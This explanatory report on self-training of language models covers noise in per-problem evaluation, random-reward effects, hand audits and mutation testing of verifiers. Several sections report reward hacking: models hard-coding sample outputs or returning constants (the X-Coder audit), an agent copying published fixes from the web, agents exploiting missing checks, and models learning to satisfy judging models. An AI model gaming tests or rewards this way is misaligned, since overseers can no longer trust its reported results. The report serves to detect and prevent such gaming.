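Average accuracy can hide a model's gains and losses on individual problems, so some researchers track each problem separately. This makes noise harder to deal with, because each apparent gain or loss compares two uncertain measurements. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own solutions for three rounds and evaluated an untrained copy in the same way. They found seven ways the measurements could support a wrong conclusion.

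The untrained model's 6 false discoveries and 9 false losses on 200 problems came from relying on one answer per problem. Xu and colleagues had set the model to always choose the most probable next word, which should give the same answer every time, but the server processes requests in batches, and this affects the output. Between two passes, 16 verdicts changed when many requests ran at once, and 4 changed when requests ran one at a time. One problem counted as lost even though the model solved it in 90% of sampled attempts on both occasions.

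Xu and colleagues replaced the single answer with 128 sampled attempts. They counted an unsolved problem as solved only when its solve rate reached 59%, and a solved problem as unsolved only when its rate fell below 41%. Under this rule, the untrained model gained no problems and lost one.

Claims of new ability often rest on a different count, the number of problems that a model never solved before training and solved at least once afterwards. The researchers applied this count to an untrained model, using 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model failed 25 of them in all 128 attempts, then solved 7 of those 25 when given another 128 attempts. By the usual definition, it had gained the ability to solve 28% of the problems it had failed, without any training.

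The model solved each of the seven problems exactly once. A count of zero shows that success is rare but doesn't rule it out. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail 128 times in a row 28% of the time, and then has a 72% chance of at least one success in the next 128 attempts.

Requiring two successes would remove all seven false gains in the null control, but that control was measured only once. The study had 11 independent evaluations of the untrained model, one from the start of each training run, which could be paired in 110 ways as "before" and "after". Across all the pairs, 5.8% of the unreached problems still appeared to become solvable under the stricter rule, and 13.6% did in the worst pair. In one run, training on majority votes brought 1 of 21 unreached problems (4.8%) above the threshold, which is no better than no training. With only four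 evaluations of the untrained model, the estimated rate of false gains could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%.

*A limit on answer length* can make a better model look worse. For comparison with their self-trained models, Xu and colleagues distilled a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, into Qwen3-8B by training Qwen3-8B on the larger model's solutions. The distilled model copied the wordy style of those solutions and hit the length limit far more often, which cut off the final answer. It appeared to have forgotten 177 of 1,163 problems, more than either self-trained model. Among the answers it finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, although these may come disproportionately from easier problems.

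The other three mistakes all involve too little data:

- *Too few problems.* A pilot with 112 problems produced 24 gains and losses. Detecting the difference that the researchers saw between two training methods would take about 249 for each method.
- *One training run.* Majority-vote training lost 0.55 problems for each one gained in one run, but 1.53 and 1.33 in two others on the same evaluation problems. One run would have shown a method that mostly helps, and either of the others one that mostly harms.
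- *A tiny safety test.* With ten harmful requests, training seemed to make the model 10 percentage points less likely to refuse. With 50 requests the effect disappeared. Three repeats of the larger test on one stored model gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the middle one was statistically significant.

### Comparing with a pooled baseline

To avoid choosing a threshold, Xu and colleagues combined the 11 evaluations of the untrained model into one baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem. They then used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a result at least as good as the trained model's if training had changed nothing.

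Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in 1,408 attempts (11 evaluations of 128) and the trained model solved it once in 128. If the two models are equally able, the chance that the one success came from the trained model is 128/1,536, or 8.3%, which is weak evidence of improvement. If the trained model solved it twice, the chance that both successes came from it is (128/1,536) × (127/1,535), or 0.7%. That is enough to count as an improvement, even after a correction for testing 60 problems at once. With only one baseline evaluation, the trained model would need seven successes.

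The researchers checked the test by holding out each evaluation of the untrained model in turn and treating it as if it came from the trained model. The test found no improvement in 660 comparisons.

They then applied it to models trained on roughly the same number of solutions to problems from a common pool. The methods differed mainly in where the solutions came from and how the loop decided which to keep. The middle column counts improvements among the 22 AIME problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts:

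| Training | Rarely solved problems improved | Change in AIME accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, kept by majority vote (three runs) | 2, 1, 0 | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 |
| Own solutions, kept by correct answer (one run) | 2 | +1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on majority votes (one run) | 1 | +1.6 |
| Solutions from the larger model (three runs) | 10, 11, 8 | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 |

Distillation improved 8 to 11 of the rarely solved problems, and self-training improved 0 to 2. Distillation from the larger model also raised accuracy on easier problems, but it still had an extra benefit on the rarely solved ones in a statistical model that adjusted for this overall gain. Training on majority votes had no such extra benefit.

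There is much less evidence about entirely new abilities. The untrained model never solved 10 of the 22 problems. Each distillation run raised the solve rate on two to four of these, and each self-training run on at most one. Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the methods on these ten problems. The test was sensitive enough to suggest that no form of self-training raised the solve rate on any of the ten above about 2.4%. These results come from one model and three short rounds of training, so they do not show what longer training could do.

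The reinforcement-learning row needs more caution than the others. All three runs of that method collapsed into endless repetition, and the researchers completed only the one in the table. In another run, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% just as the model failed, while the share of evaluation answers cut off by the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

Self-training had real effects on easier problems. Xu and colleagues built a set of 1,163 problems that the model solved about half the time, where gains and losses are easiest to see. After training on its own correct solutions, the model gained 149 problems and lost 106, and its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. An untrained model evaluated the same number of times typically gains 10 and loses 8. More than half the losses were larger than any change in solve rate that the untrained model showed.

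Those losses would not have shown up on a difficult benchmark. When the researchers trained a model on majority votes for the AIME problems themselves, about 70% of the votes were wrong, yet the model lost none of the eight problems it could have lost.

### Sharpening and new ability

A model can become more reliable at problems it already solves occasionally, or it can start to solve problems that were out of reach. Researchers call the first kind of improvement *sharpening*. Accuracy on a single attempt rises in both cases, so they also measure *pass@k*, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, its chance of being solved is

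1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves one of them half the time and never solves the other:

| Attempts per problem | Average before training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is better with one or eight attempts. With 64 it is worse, because it has concentrated on one problem and lost the ability to solve the other. A crossover like this is evidence of sharpening.

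Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found one in a self-training loop with an exact checker. The model, Qwen3-4B, saw two examples of a text transformation and had to write a short program that also worked on further examples. An interpreter checked the programs. In each of two training rounds, the loop kept only the model's own programs that passed, and no larger model took part. Strozzi tested the result on two sets of 200 tasks:

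| Tasks and attempts | Solved before training | Solved after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Easier, 8 attempts | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier, 64 attempts | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder, 8 attempts | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder, 64 attempts | 57.5% | 52.5% |

Strozzi repeated the training four times. Each time, on both sets, the untrained model solved 6 to 15 more tasks than the trained one when given 64 attempts. The gains at eight attempts also shrank. On the easier tasks, the average gain fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second.

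This narrowing was not visible in the training data, where the number of different correct programs that the loop collected for each solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05. A developer who tracked only this variety would have wrongly expected the model to cover more tasks.

Some categories of task seemed to go from impossible to solvable because the test included at most five tasks from each. With more tasks, the success rate in such categories was between 5% and 38% before any self-training. The seven AIME problems involved the same mistake, but with too few attempts rather than too few tasks.

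The study covers one small model, one kind of task and two rounds, and its loop could train only on solutions the model already produced. Strozzi cites ProRL, a much longer reinforcement-learning run on varied tasks, which reportedly raised pass@k at every k tested and produced a model that solved problems on which the starting model always failed. A crossover in one training run therefore does not establish a limit on self-training in general. Sharpening is also a real gain in reliability, and it is illusory only when someone presents it as new ability.

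### Gains from random rewards

A large gain on a benchmark may have little to do with the verifier. In the best-known example, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo2, or made them worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

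One explanation is *contamination*, meaning that the test problems were in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On this view, training with any reward can bring out answers the model has memorised. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this explanation with a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, on which only correct rewards gave consistent gains.

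*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports similar results from rewarding wrong answers, which improved the newer Qwen3-8B but not Llama or OLMo. But Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of memorisation than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so contamination may matter less for it.

Contamination can also hide a real improvement. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that if memorised answers have already inflated the starting score, further training has less room to raise it.

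Another possible explanation is *clipping*, which many reinforcement-learning methods use to limit how far one update can change the probability of an output. Clipping may favour outputs the model is already likely to produce. For Qwen's mathematics models, these include reasoning written in the style of computer code, which could raise accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. It attributes them to the strength of the model, since a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

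Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that neither contamination nor the quality of the answers can fully explain the gains. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. At the end of the main phase, when the model had read mostly web text, correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly afterwards, once its training included more task-specific data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a baseline of 13.5%.

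They then trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When trained on answers from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When trained on answers from the earlier version, they gained 4.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. Since both versions trained on the same answers in each comparison, something about the later version other than the quality of its answers made it gain more.

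The model was responding partly to the instruction. In another experiment, the researchers replaced every question with random text but kept the request to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and write the answer in a set format. The best of 32 runs on a slightly later version rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23%. There was nothing to solve in either case, so the training must have brought out a way of working that the model already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this could be something as superficial as producing answers more reliably.

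Selecting the best runs can also be misleading. When the later version trained on the earlier one's answers, one run reached 80%, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. The 26.8-point average gain from random rewards came mostly from four of eight runs. Across 12 saved versions from the later phase of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain.

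These results show that contamination cannot fully explain OLMo's gains on new arithmetic problems, but it could still fully explain Qwen's gains on MATH-500, where the evidence of memorisation is strong. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

Random rewards are therefore a useful null control for any loop that trains on a verifier's output. In the Qwen example, correct rewards produced a gain 7.7 points larger than random ones did, and only that difference is evidence that the verifier helped. The majority-vote experiments of Shafayat and colleagues used the same Qwen model, so the votes may have contributed little to some of their early gains. The control has to start from the same version of the model as the real run and be repeated several times, because the effect of random rewards varies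 greatly between versions and between runs.

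## Auditing samples by hand

Tan read five answers and discovered that a model had earned its reward by returning 0. A null control can't reveal this, because it only measures how much of a gain chance can produce. Bailey and colleagues likewise wrote their Guide's scoring rules after noticing flawed theorems in a trial run. Auditors can't read a million puzzle-solution pairs, so they read a sample. A badly drawn sample can miss a fault that is common in one part of the data, and readers can overlook faults even in a good sample.

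### Drawing the sample

An audit should cover the accepted tasks, their tests and the accepted solutions, since any of these can be empty while the others look sound. It should also cover rejected work, because that is where correct solutions the verifier wrongly rejected will be. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes errors in both directions in a collection of tasks for command-line agents. Some agents earned the full reward by finding leaked answers or exploiting missing checks, while some correct solutions earned nothing because the verifier had a wrong reference answer or contradicted itself.

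Auditors should divide the pool by training round, reward and solve rate, then sample at random within each group. Faults that training reinforces are most common in late rounds, and false positives are most common on hard tasks, where most attempts are wrong. Suppose the latest round supplied 10% of the accepted solutions and 20% of those are hard-coded, while the earlier rounds are clean. The fault then affects 2% of the pool. An auditor who samples the whole pool has to read 149 solutions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, but 14 from the latest round are enough. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor weights each group's rate by its share of the pool, here 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 20% = 2%.

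### Questions and verdicts

For each task, the auditor writes down what a correct answer must do. For each test, they name a wrong program that the test would reject. For each solution, they choose an input that the tests do not cover, work out the correct output, and check whether the program produces it. These checks are harder to do carelessly than asking "Does this look right?"

An auditor should list a task's requirements before reading its tests, because someone who has seen the tests may take them as the definition of the task. Reflection, an AI company that trains open models, applies this rule to a model that reviews programming tasks (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The model lists the requirements it can find in the prompt and the starting code, and only then checks whether the hidden tests enforce each one.

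Auditors should not know an item's reward, its round or the verifier's verdict, because any of these could sway them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at coding tasks without telling it which attempts had passed. The auditing model saw the problem and the full record of each attempt. It found that the agent had looked up the published fix on the web in 57% of attempts and searched the repository's history in 9%. Auditors should support each of their verdicts with evidence, such as a line of code or an input that breaks the program, so that someone else can check it.

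Some items also need a second reader. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited attempts that had passed their benchmarks' checks. Two of the researchers separately judged whether 39 of these passes were legitimate, and they agreed on 34, or 87%. That sounds reassuring, but people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

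κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here chance agreement was about 83%, so κ was only 0.25. The same reader was harsher in every disagreement and, judging by the figures, flagged six passes while the other flagged one. The two were applying different standards, which an audit with only one reader would not have revealed.

### What auditors find

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, sort the ways of exploiting a reward in code into 54 categories. For a first audit, five are enough:

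| Finding | Example | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | A packing program that always returns 0 | Change the input and see whether the output changes |
| Hard-coded cases | `if xs == [5, 1, 3]: return 3` | Alter one value in a tested input |
| Empty assertion | `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) is not None` | Run the test on a program that is plainly wrong |
| Duplicate | A problem about chickens and rabbits, retold with vehicles | Compare the solution methods |
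| Unneeded complexity | A theorem that ends in a long chain of "or" | Remove a part and see whether the solution changes |

Each pattern is a reason to look closer but not proof of gaming, because a constant is sometimes the right answer and many correct programs treat an empty list as a special case.

Reading items one at a time rarely exposes duplicates. If a pool of 100,000 tasks consists of 50,000 duplicate pairs, a random sample of 100 tasks has about a 5% chance of including at least one complete pair. Auditors therefore have to compare each sampled task with its closest matches in the whole pool.

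Some gaming is not visible in the finished work alone. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. In one task, two judging models both flagged the same 41 runs as gaming the evaluation. For all 41, the judging models relied on the record of the agent's steps, because the submitted code did not directly show the problem. An audit of agents should therefore include these records as well as the final code.

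### How many items to read

Let q be the share of faulty items in a large pool, and c the chance that the auditor recognises a faulty item on reading it. The probability of finding no faults in n randomly chosen items is

(1 − cq)ⁿ.

Suppose the auditor recognises every fault (c = 1) and finds none in 100 items. If 3% of the pool were faulty, this would happen only 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. In general, finding no faults in n items gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the fault rate. If a fault affects 2% of the pool, the auditor needs to check 149 items to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

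An auditor who misses half the cases sees a 2% fault as if it were a 1% fault, which roughly doubles both figures:

| | Auditor catches every case | Auditor misses half |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate still possible after finding none in 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Items to read for a 95% chance of finding a 2% fault | 149 | 299 |

Auditors can estimate c, the share of faults a reader catches, by planting items with known faults in the sample. They need to plant more than a handful, because a small number gives an imprecise estimate. If a reader finds 10 of 20 planted faults, the 95% interval for c runs from about 30% to 70%. If the reader finds no other faults in 100 items, the upper bound on the true fault rate is between 4% and 10%, depending on c.

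The formula also assumes items are independent. Solutions to the same problem often share a fault, so 700 solutions to 175 problems contain less information than one solution to each of 700 problems.

### The X-Coder audit

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models for programming contests on tasks, solutions and tests written by larger models. The researchers took the tests' expected outputs from a vote among those models' solutions. After reinforcement learning, they read 700 of the trained model's programs by hand, four for each of 175 problems in LiveCodeBench. They found a hacking pattern in 60 programs (8.6%), of which 56 hard-coded sample inputs and outputs and four printed a constant or a similarly empty guess.

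| | Passed the hidden tests | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking pattern | 1 | 59 |
| No hacking pattern | 565 | 75 |

The one hacked program that passed also contained a correct general algorithm, so it did not need its hard-coded samples to pass. Counting it as a failure would have lowered the pass rate only from 80.9% to 80.7%. Visible gaming was fairly common, but it did not inflate the score, because a program that handles only the samples fails on new inputs.

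The pattern was a sign of failure, appearing in 44% of the programs that failed and 0.2% of those that passed. The model may hard-code samples when it has not found a better solution or has run out of room to reason. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the model is close to its length limit, abandons its approach and writes, "Given the time, we output the following solution in Python for the sample."

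The result does not show that gaming was harmless during training. The benchmark gives no credit for passing only some of the tests, but the training reward was five times the share of tests passed. If two of 20 tests used the samples, a program that hard-coded the sample answers would earn 0.5, while an honest attempt that failed every test would earn 0. Wu and colleagues report that the model occasionally exploited edge cases for partial reward late in training. The audit covered only benchmark attempts, so it cannot show how often training reinforced this.

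The audit also looked for recognisable patterns, which ordinary bugs don't have, so some of the 565 apparently clean programs that passed could still be wrong in ways that the hidden tests miss. The paper doesn't explain why the pass rate is 81% when its two main models score 55.8% and 63.4% on the same version of the benchmark. If the 700 programs came from an unusually successful set of attempts, hard-coding may be more common in general, since it occurs mostly in programs that fail.

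Wu and colleagues also audited the training data. They read 150 randomly chosen tasks and judged 90.0% of them well defined. The selected solution and the tests' expected outputs were correct for 87.3%. In an earlier check on human-written contest problems with trusted outputs, only 5.3% of the voted outputs were wrong, less than half the rate for the synthetic tasks. The audit sample is small, so the true share of synthetic tasks with wrong outputs could be anywhere from 8% to 19%. But 94% of the wrong outputs in the audit had the same cause. For tasks that asked for a function and specified no input and output format, the pipeline had produced tests with empty expected outputs. The researchers added a simple rule that removes such tests, which a program can apply to all 200,000 tasks.

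### How well people recognise wrong code

Missing half the cases is a realistic assumption. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with a model-written assertion about its result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which gives a Youden's index of 0.23. They were equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better.

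In the hardest example, a function returns the distinct values that two lists share, in order. The incorrect assertion kept repeated values from the first list, so it required [1, 1] instead of [1] for the inputs [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

All the incorrect assertions in the experiment reject some correct results. Assertions that accept too much are more dangerous for a self-training loop, and the programmers were not much better at spotting those. Their ratings of how fully an assertion described the function correlated at only 0.18 with a measure of how many bugs it could catch.

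Reviewers also raise false alarms, which can outnumber the real faults they find when faults are rare. Suppose 2% of assertions are wrong. At the error rates in this experiment, a reviewer who reads 100 would flag about 27, of which only one would be wrong. Auditors therefore have to confirm each flag, ideally with an input that makes the item fail.

Programmers who wrongly accepted an assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who correctly rejected one took 123. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. Of their 50 judgements, 11 were wrong, and seven of those involved intuition. When these programmers tried a counterexample, they were usually confirming a suspicion they already had. This is a good reason to require auditors to attempt a counterexample for every item, including those that look fine.

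In the main experiment, reading each assertion took a little over two minutes, and a pilot study had found that attention began to slip after ten assertions. At that pace, reading 299 items would take 11 hours over 30 sittings.

### Models as first readers

A model can read every sample and pass suspicious ones to people. Reflection used models this way both when selecting tasks and during training. For each programming task, model judges assessed whether the description determined every tested requirement, whether the tests enforced the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or incomplete program could pass. A model answered each question three times, and one unfavourable answer was enough to reject the task. If each answer has an independent 50% chance of missing a fault, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. But if each answer also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good task,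 three answers to a question would lead to the rejection of 27% of good tasks. Repeated answers from one model are less independent than these calculations assume.

During training, a judge examined the code of programming and terminal solutions that had passed their tests. If it found reward hacking, the solution lost its credit for correctness. The researchers updated the judge's instructions as the model discovered new tricks. Other judges investigated tasks that no attempt had solved, to decide whether each was truly hard, poorly specified, broken or wrongly graded, and checked suspicious passes for signs of exploiting a gap in the tests. For the terminal tasks, human experts compared the automated quality checks with their own judgements, which helped the team correct the instructions.

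A judge that can cancel a reward is part of the verifier, so the model may learn to satisfy it, as happened with Zhou's panel of judges. A different reader then needs to audit the samples. Reflection's judge also saw only the final code, so it could have missed the kind of gaming that appeared only in the agents' steps in *BAITBENCH*. The team separately monitored the model's written reasoning for signs of intent to hack, but did not use this monitoring as a reward.

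Model judges do well on obvious cases. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, let agents easily hard-code answers or edit the test files, and found that a judge was highly effective when the hacking was unambiguous. Luo and colleagues used several judges, the second of which was assigned to argue against the first one's verdict. The combined verdicts matched the human readers' on all 31 attempts that both readers had put in the same category. Those are the easier cases, though, and by the earlier formula, no errors in 31 is consistent with an error rate of up to 9%.

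Plausible mistakes are much harder to catch. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stronger set of tests. The models could run code and write their own tests. They accepted 65% to 78% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% to 51% at high effort. Across all models and effort levels, they rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones.

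Some of those misses are debatable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the bug report may not require what the failing test checks. Still, the rates show how to combine models with human readers. Suppose 200 of 10,000 accepted solutions are wrong, and a model with these error rates reads them all:

| | Solutions | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 964 | 82 | 8.5% |
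| Not flagged | 9,036 | 118 | 1.3% |

A person who reads solutions flagged by the model finds faults about four times as often as one who reads solutions at random. But most of the faults are in the larger group of solutions that the model accepted, so the human sample has to include some of those too. Review by a model is cheap compared with review by a person. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a review by the most expensive model cost about nine cents.

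In the census of self-improvement studies by Chen and colleagues, a model-based assistant did most of the reading. In the random sample that a person also coded, the assistant's entries matched the final ones in 81% of 900 cases. That figure may be too high, because the third reader, who did not know which entries were the assistant's, examined only the disagreements. Any mistake that the person and the assistant shared was therefore counted as correct. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by rechecking all 90 of their labels, including those that the reviewing models had agreed with, and they changed 11.

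The assistant's errors were also systematic. In the 29 sampled studies that stayed in the census, it recorded that 66% had evaluated their results on tasks not used for selection, compared with 41% in the final entries. It recorded that 17% had presented their results as broader than the setting they tested, compared with 55% in the final entries. It also missed most of the null controls, finding them in 7% of the studies instead of 28%. Reading more studies would not have corrected these figures, because the assistant would probably have made the same mistakes on those too.

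## Attacking the tests and the verifier before training

Before developers use a check as a reward, they can attack it by trying to pass it without doing the task. If it accepts a solution they know is wrong, they have found a false positive that the model might otherwise have found and been rewarded for during training. Because they already know the solution is wrong, they don't have to rely on a reader, who could miss the error.

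### Submissions that do nothing

The simplest attack is to submit nothing, or to give the same answer every time. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents are graded mainly on whether the company's database ends in the right state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. In some of these tasks, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can also pass. Training with this check as the reward would reinforce inaction. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark of tool use, an agent that gives one fixed reply and uses no tools passes none of the 397 validation tasks.

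Developers should also submit a solution known to be correct and confirm that it passes. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) generates command-line tasks with solutions and tests, and keeps a task only if its solution earns the full reward. That requirement catches broken tests but misses tests that check nothing, since a correct solution passes those too.

### Mutants and the mutation score

A more demanding attack uses *mutants*, copies of a correct program that each contain one deliberate change. Good tests accept the original and reject the faulty copies. Here is a correct median function:

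```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    n = len(xs)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return xs[n // 2]
    return (xs[n // 2 - 1] + xs[n // 2]) / 2
```

Suppose the tests require a median of 3 for [3], 3 for [5, 1, 3] and 2 for [2, 2]. Ten mutants give these results:

| Change to the function | Result |
|---|---|
| Leaves the list unsorted | Rejected |
| Swaps the odd and even cases | Rejected |
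| Odd length: returns the value below the middle | Rejected |
| Odd length: returns the value above the middle | Rejected |
| Even length: subtracts the middle values instead of adding them | Rejected |
| Even length: does not divide by 2 | Rejected |
| Even length: returns the upper middle value | Survives |
| Even length: returns the lower middle value | Survives |
| Even length: averages the smallest and largest values | Survives |
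| Sorts in descending order | Survives |

The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests reject, here 6/10 = 60%. Three of the four surviving mutants are real faults, and all three affect lists of even length. The tests miss them because the only even-length test uses two equal values, so the lower value, the upper value and any average of the two are the same.

Testing the list [1, 2, 3, 10], whose median is 2.5, exposes all three faults. The more obvious choice, [1, 2, 3, 4], has the same median but exposes only two of them, because the average of its smallest and largest values is also 2.5.

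The original three tests already reach 100% line coverage of the function, but they still pass when some of its lines do the wrong thing.

The fourth survivor returns the right median for every list, because reversing a list leaves its middle value, or middle pair, in the same place. It is therefore an *equivalent mutant*, which no correct test can reject. Excluding it gives a score of 6/9, or 67%.

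No program can recognise equivalent mutants in every case. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that such mutants make up 5% to 20% of those generated. It is still risky to assume that a mutant is equivalent because it passes the tests. One of the researchers examined 65 model-written mutants that had passed a very large set of tests, and found that 49 contained real bugs and 9 were equivalent. The classification of the other 7 depended on how one read an ambiguous task.

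A test that always fails would reject every mutant, so tests that fail on the correct program must not count towards the score. This matters for model-written tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave coding agents detailed descriptions of 165 applications and had them write tests without seeing the code. On average, the real application passed 88% of the tests. But the tests from the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, rejected only 55.5% of the mutants, each of which broke a single requirement. Those from GPT-6 Astra rejected 50.1%, and those from the other four models less than 40%. In one case, the application had to accept several file paths, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one and missed a mutant that ignored the second. The same agents wrote applications that passed 82% of the reference tests on average, so their tests were a poor guide to what they could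 build.

### How far scores fell under stronger tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used mutants to strengthen SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Its tests come from the developers who made the original changes, and they mostly check those particular changes.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model writes tests from the report and the reference fix, then adds tests for any related lines that no test has run yet. In the second, a model writes wrong versions of the fix that pass the original tests. If a wrong version also passes the new tests, a model writes another test to reject it. If a new test rejects an equivalent mutant, which behaves the same as the reference fix, the test is too strict and a model loosens it.

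Yu and colleagues then reran 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) with which the 30 leading agents had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. An experiment that added the stages one at a time shows how much each contributed:

| Tests | Tasks on which a passing patch now fails | Average fall in score (points) |
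|---|---|---|
| First model-written tests | 190 | 10.3 |
| With tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 |
| With tests aimed at mutants | 251 | 14.6 |

Raising coverage exposed weaknesses in 8 more tasks, and attacking with mutants exposed 53 more.

Some of the rejections were unfair because the new tests demanded details specific to the reference fix. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand, found this problem in 53, and corrected the tests. The results above use the corrected tests. When they excluded the 53 tasks instead, the tests rejected 15.2% of the patches and the average score fell by 11.2 points.

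Even that may include debatable cases. In one task, agents had to change how Django passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches failed because they did not convert non-text passwords, such as numbers, to text. The reference fix converts them, but the paper's summary of the request does not include this requirement.

Harder tasks did not have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent scored 45.9% overall, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points.

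### Rewarding tests for catching new mutants

A mutation score can also serve as a reward for a model that writes tests. But if every rejected mutant earned a point, the model could keep testing for the same easy faults. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of repetition in CodeRM-8B, an existing test-writing model. When CodeRM-8B wrote 20 tests for a function, the first five typically accounted for more than 85% of the final mutation score.

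MIST-RL rewards a test only for mutants that every earlier test missed. Suppose a model writes these tests for the median function, in this order:

| Input | Mutants rejected | Of which new |
|---|---|---|
| [5, 1, 3] | 4 | 4 |
| [3] | 1 | 0 |
| [2, 2] | 2 | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3, 10] | 6 | 3 |

The second test finds nothing new, so it gets a penalty, which would be larger later in the sequence. A test that fails on the correct program also gets a penalty and ends the sequence. The full reward gives more weight to mutants in complicated code and adds a bonus for specific assertions.

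This training raised CodeRM-8B's mutation score on an extended version of HumanEval from 45.5% to 74.0%, while the average number of tests fell from 7.6 to 6.1. When the reward ignored what earlier tests had caught, the score reached only 65.1%. Without the penalty for redundant tests, the average suite grew to 14.2 tests.

In one task, a function checks whether rotating a list can put it in order, and a mutant version skips rotations by one position. CodeRM-8B tested [3, 4, 5, 1, 2], which needs a longer rotation, so the mutant survived. The trained model tested [2, 1], which exposes the mutant because it needs a rotation by one position.

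The better tests were only slightly more useful for choosing programs. With ten candidates per problem, the tests from MIST-RL selected a correct program 48.8% of the time, compared with 45.7% for CodeRM-8B. That is a difference of about five problems out of 164. With 20 candidates, the difference was about two problems. One reason may be that a quarter of the trained model's tests still failed on the correct solution.

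MIST-RL needs a correct program to mutate. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses the model's own patch instead. In its worked example, an adversary writes eight wrong variants of the patch, and a test gets credit for a variant only if an assertion fails, not if there is a crash.

This requires no reference solution. But if the patch itself is wrong, one of its supposedly wrong variants could be the correct program, and a test would earn credit for rejecting it.

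### Fuzzing the verifier

Attacks on the tests can miss bugs in the surrounding software that extracts answers, reads structured data and stops programs that run too long. *Fuzzing* means feeding such software many odd or malformed inputs.

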